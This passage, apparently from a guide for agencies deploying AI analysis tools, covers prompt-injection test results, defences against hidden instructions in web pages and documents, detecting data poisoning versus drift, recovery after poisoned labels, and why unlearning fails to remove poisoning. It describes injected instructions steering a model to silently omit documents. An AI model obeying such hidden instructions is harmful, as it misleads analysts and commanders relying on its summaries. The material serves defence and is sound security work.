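| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.6 percent | 0 percent |

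The coding figures come from a stress test, since the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios used for testing. A separate safety filter sent about 64 percent of the coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. An agency therefore has to test the whole product, including any model that can replace the approved one without notice.

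OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and the blog Schneier on Security calls it impossible to prevent in the general case. A reader of that blog objected that a different kind of model might separate instructions from data. For the models now in use, an agency should assume that some hidden instructions will work and limit what those instructions can do.

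### Limiting what a false source can do

Approved document collections keep out most planted material. For settled facts, such as a unit's home base, the tool can limit its search to documents that staff have reviewed and return open web pages separately as leads. Few people should be able to add or change approved documents, and each document needs an expiry rule like those for target records. The tool also has to enforce each user's clearance because, as the opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out, a summary can reveal protected information from documents that its reader isn't allowed to open.

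A closed collection works badly for questions about a new event, because the approved documents won't mention it yet. For these questions, the tool should show the analyst the source of each claim beside it, with the date of the evidence and the exact passage. It should also list the documents it retrieved but didn't use, since citations don't show what was left out. Ordinary software should produce that list from its own logs, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction to ignore a document might also leave it off the list.

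Separating data from instructions takes several steps. Software can compare the text it extracted from a page with the words visible on screen and flag any difference. This will raise false alarms, because many harmless pages contain hidden menus. Developers can also divide the work between two models. One reads the untrusted page but can't send messages, run programs or change files, and it returns only fixed fields such as a name, place and date. The other can use tools but never sees the page. A hidden instruction then has no direct route to a tool, although a false date can still get through.

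Anthropic's browser products check both incoming content and the actions a model tries to take. With both checks on, none of the 1,100 attempted attacks on Fable 5.1 during browsing succeeded. Blocking dangerous actions does less for an analyst whose tool only writes summaries, because the tool can leave out a document without taking a forbidden action.

Human reviewers should concentrate on the claims a decision depends on. If a summary makes 40 claims and the case for a strike depends on three, a reviewer can open the original sources for those three and search separately for evidence against them. Reading only the summary checks its style more than its accuracy. The Cipher Brief article recommends defining what a reviewer must verify and which decisions an AI tool can never make alone.

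### Telling drift from an attack

Live inputs can also mislead a model when nobody has planted false data, because the world changes and no longer matches the training data. NSA and its partners recommend monitoring both inputs and outputs for this drift. Software can compare incoming data with the training data, for instance by tracking how many images come from each sensor. This comparison gives an early warning without anyone having to label the new data. But it can miss a change in what the data means, such as when an army starts using an ordinary white lorry to carry missiles. People have to check a sample of the model's answers to measure its accuracy.

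Whether an alarm catches a slow decline in accuracy depends on what it compares each week's accuracy with. Suppose a model starts at 95 percent accuracy and loses 0.2 percentage points a week. An alarm that sounds when accuracy drops one point from the previous week will never go off. An alarm that sounds when accuracy drops three points below the original 95 percent will go off in week 15. If the model processes 10,000 vehicles a week, it will have made about 2,400 extra errors by then. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If staff reset it every four weeks, the measured loss will never exceed 0.8 points, and the three-point alarm won't go off either.

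That example assumes staff can measure accuracy exactly. If they check 1,000 random vehicles a week, chance alone will typically move the result by about 0.7 points. The fixed alarm would almost never sound by chance, but the week-to-week alarm would sound about one week in seven even if the model hadn't changed, and staff would learn to ignore it.

The joint guidance's rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. But a new sensor, a software update or the first day of a war can also change a model's inputs overnight, so the rule's reliability depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agency investigates 100 declines in performance and five are attacks. If four of those five are abrupt, but so are 19 of the other 95, only four of the 23 abrupt declines are attacks, or about 17 percent. An abrupt change is therefore worth investigating, but it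 is not enough to accuse anyone of an attack.

A patient attacker can also imitate drift. Someone who supplies corrections to a model could add a few false ones each week and produce the same 0.2-point decline as in the example. NSA and its partners recommend the usual remedy for drift, retraining regularly on the latest data, but here that would mean training on more of the attacker's corrections. Staff should screen the new data before retraining, even when the decline is gradual. Neither alarm detects a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

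The sealed original test set gives better evidence than the speed of the change. If a retrained model scores worse on that test than the previous version did, the data added between the two versions is a likely cause. If the score stays the same but accuracy on new images falls, the inputs have probably changed, through drift or deception. Staff can then check whether the errors cluster around one supplier, sensor or type of vehicle. Errors concentrated in one supplier's data need an explanation even if they built up over a year.

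### Recovering in order

NSA and its partners tell operators to plan for incidents but don't set out a full recovery procedure. Suppose an analyst discovers on 10 June that a supplier has been labelling missile launchers as lorries since 3 March. A sensible order would be:

1. **Stop ingestion.** Staff block new data from the supplier and pause automatic retraining, so that the problem stops growing. They also save a sealed copy of the affected data and logs as evidence. If the model supports urgent decisions, they restrict or suspend it under limits agreed in advance, because an argument about those limits during an incident wastes time.

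2. **Restore the last verified dataset.** This means the last version from before the first false label, not from before its discovery. If the agency signs a version on the first of each month, it needs the one from 1 March. Restoring it also removes three months of good data, which staff can screen again and return. Any search index built from the affected records needs rebuilding.

3. **Find every model and report that used the bad data.** Lineage logs should identify the models that trained on it. The search has to continue to models that learned from those models' outputs, and to reports that relied on any of them. For retrieval, the agency needs a record of which documents each answer used. Without such records, it has to treat every product from the period as suspect.

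4. **Retrain or withdraw the models.** The choice depends on how the data entered. If a false document was only in a retrieval collection, removing it and rebuilding the index is enough. If it was in a fine-tuning set, staff can discard the fine-tuned version and repeat the process from the original model with clean data. An agency usually can't retrain a foundation model it bought, so it has to withdraw the model until the vendor replaces it.

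5. **Notify readers.** The notice should name the affected claims, say whether the conclusion still stands and ask recipients to pass the correction to anyone who received a copy. A general warning that "some data may be unreliable" leaves readers to guess.

The last step can't always wait for the others. If a suspect label supports a strike planned for tonight, the commander needs a warning as soon as staff have a serious doubt, even if they can't yet say which models are affected. The full notice can follow when the search is complete.

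### Why deletion doesn't make a model forget

Deleting the supplier's false labels from storage doesn't change a model that has already trained on them, because training spread their influence across its parameters and later examples built on those changes. Retraining from the restored dataset is the most reliable remedy, but it can be expensive. Researchers in **machine unlearning** look for cheaper ways to remove the influence of chosen records. One approach, described in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, prepares for removal in advance by training a separate model on each slice of the data, as in the voting defence against poisoning. To remove a record, engineers retrain only the model that used its slice.

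Training a separate model on each slice of the data works well for removing one bad record, but less well when bad records are scattered. With 50 slices, one bad record requires retraining one model. If 250 bad records fall into slices at random, they will probably affect all 50, and the agency will have to retrain every model. Keeping each supplier's data in its own slice would confine a bad supplier to one model, but that model might learn too little about everything else.

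Other methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the records. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several of these in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. These methods can also hide knowledge without erasing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that some treated language models retained about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and about 83 percent after compression, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. An agency that compresses a model to fit its own computers could therefore undo the repair.

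Newer methods may do better than those tested in 2024, but they can remove only the influence of records that investigators have identified. If investigators find 200 of 250 poisoned records, even perfect unlearning leaves the influence of the other 50. Retraining on the same incompletely cleaned dataset has the same weakness, so step two restores a version from before the supplier's first false label. The agency can test any unlearning method by training a trial copy of its model on harmless false records, removing their influence, and checking whether it returns after compression or further training. Unless a method has passed that test, the agency should retrain a poisoned model that nominates targets before using it again.
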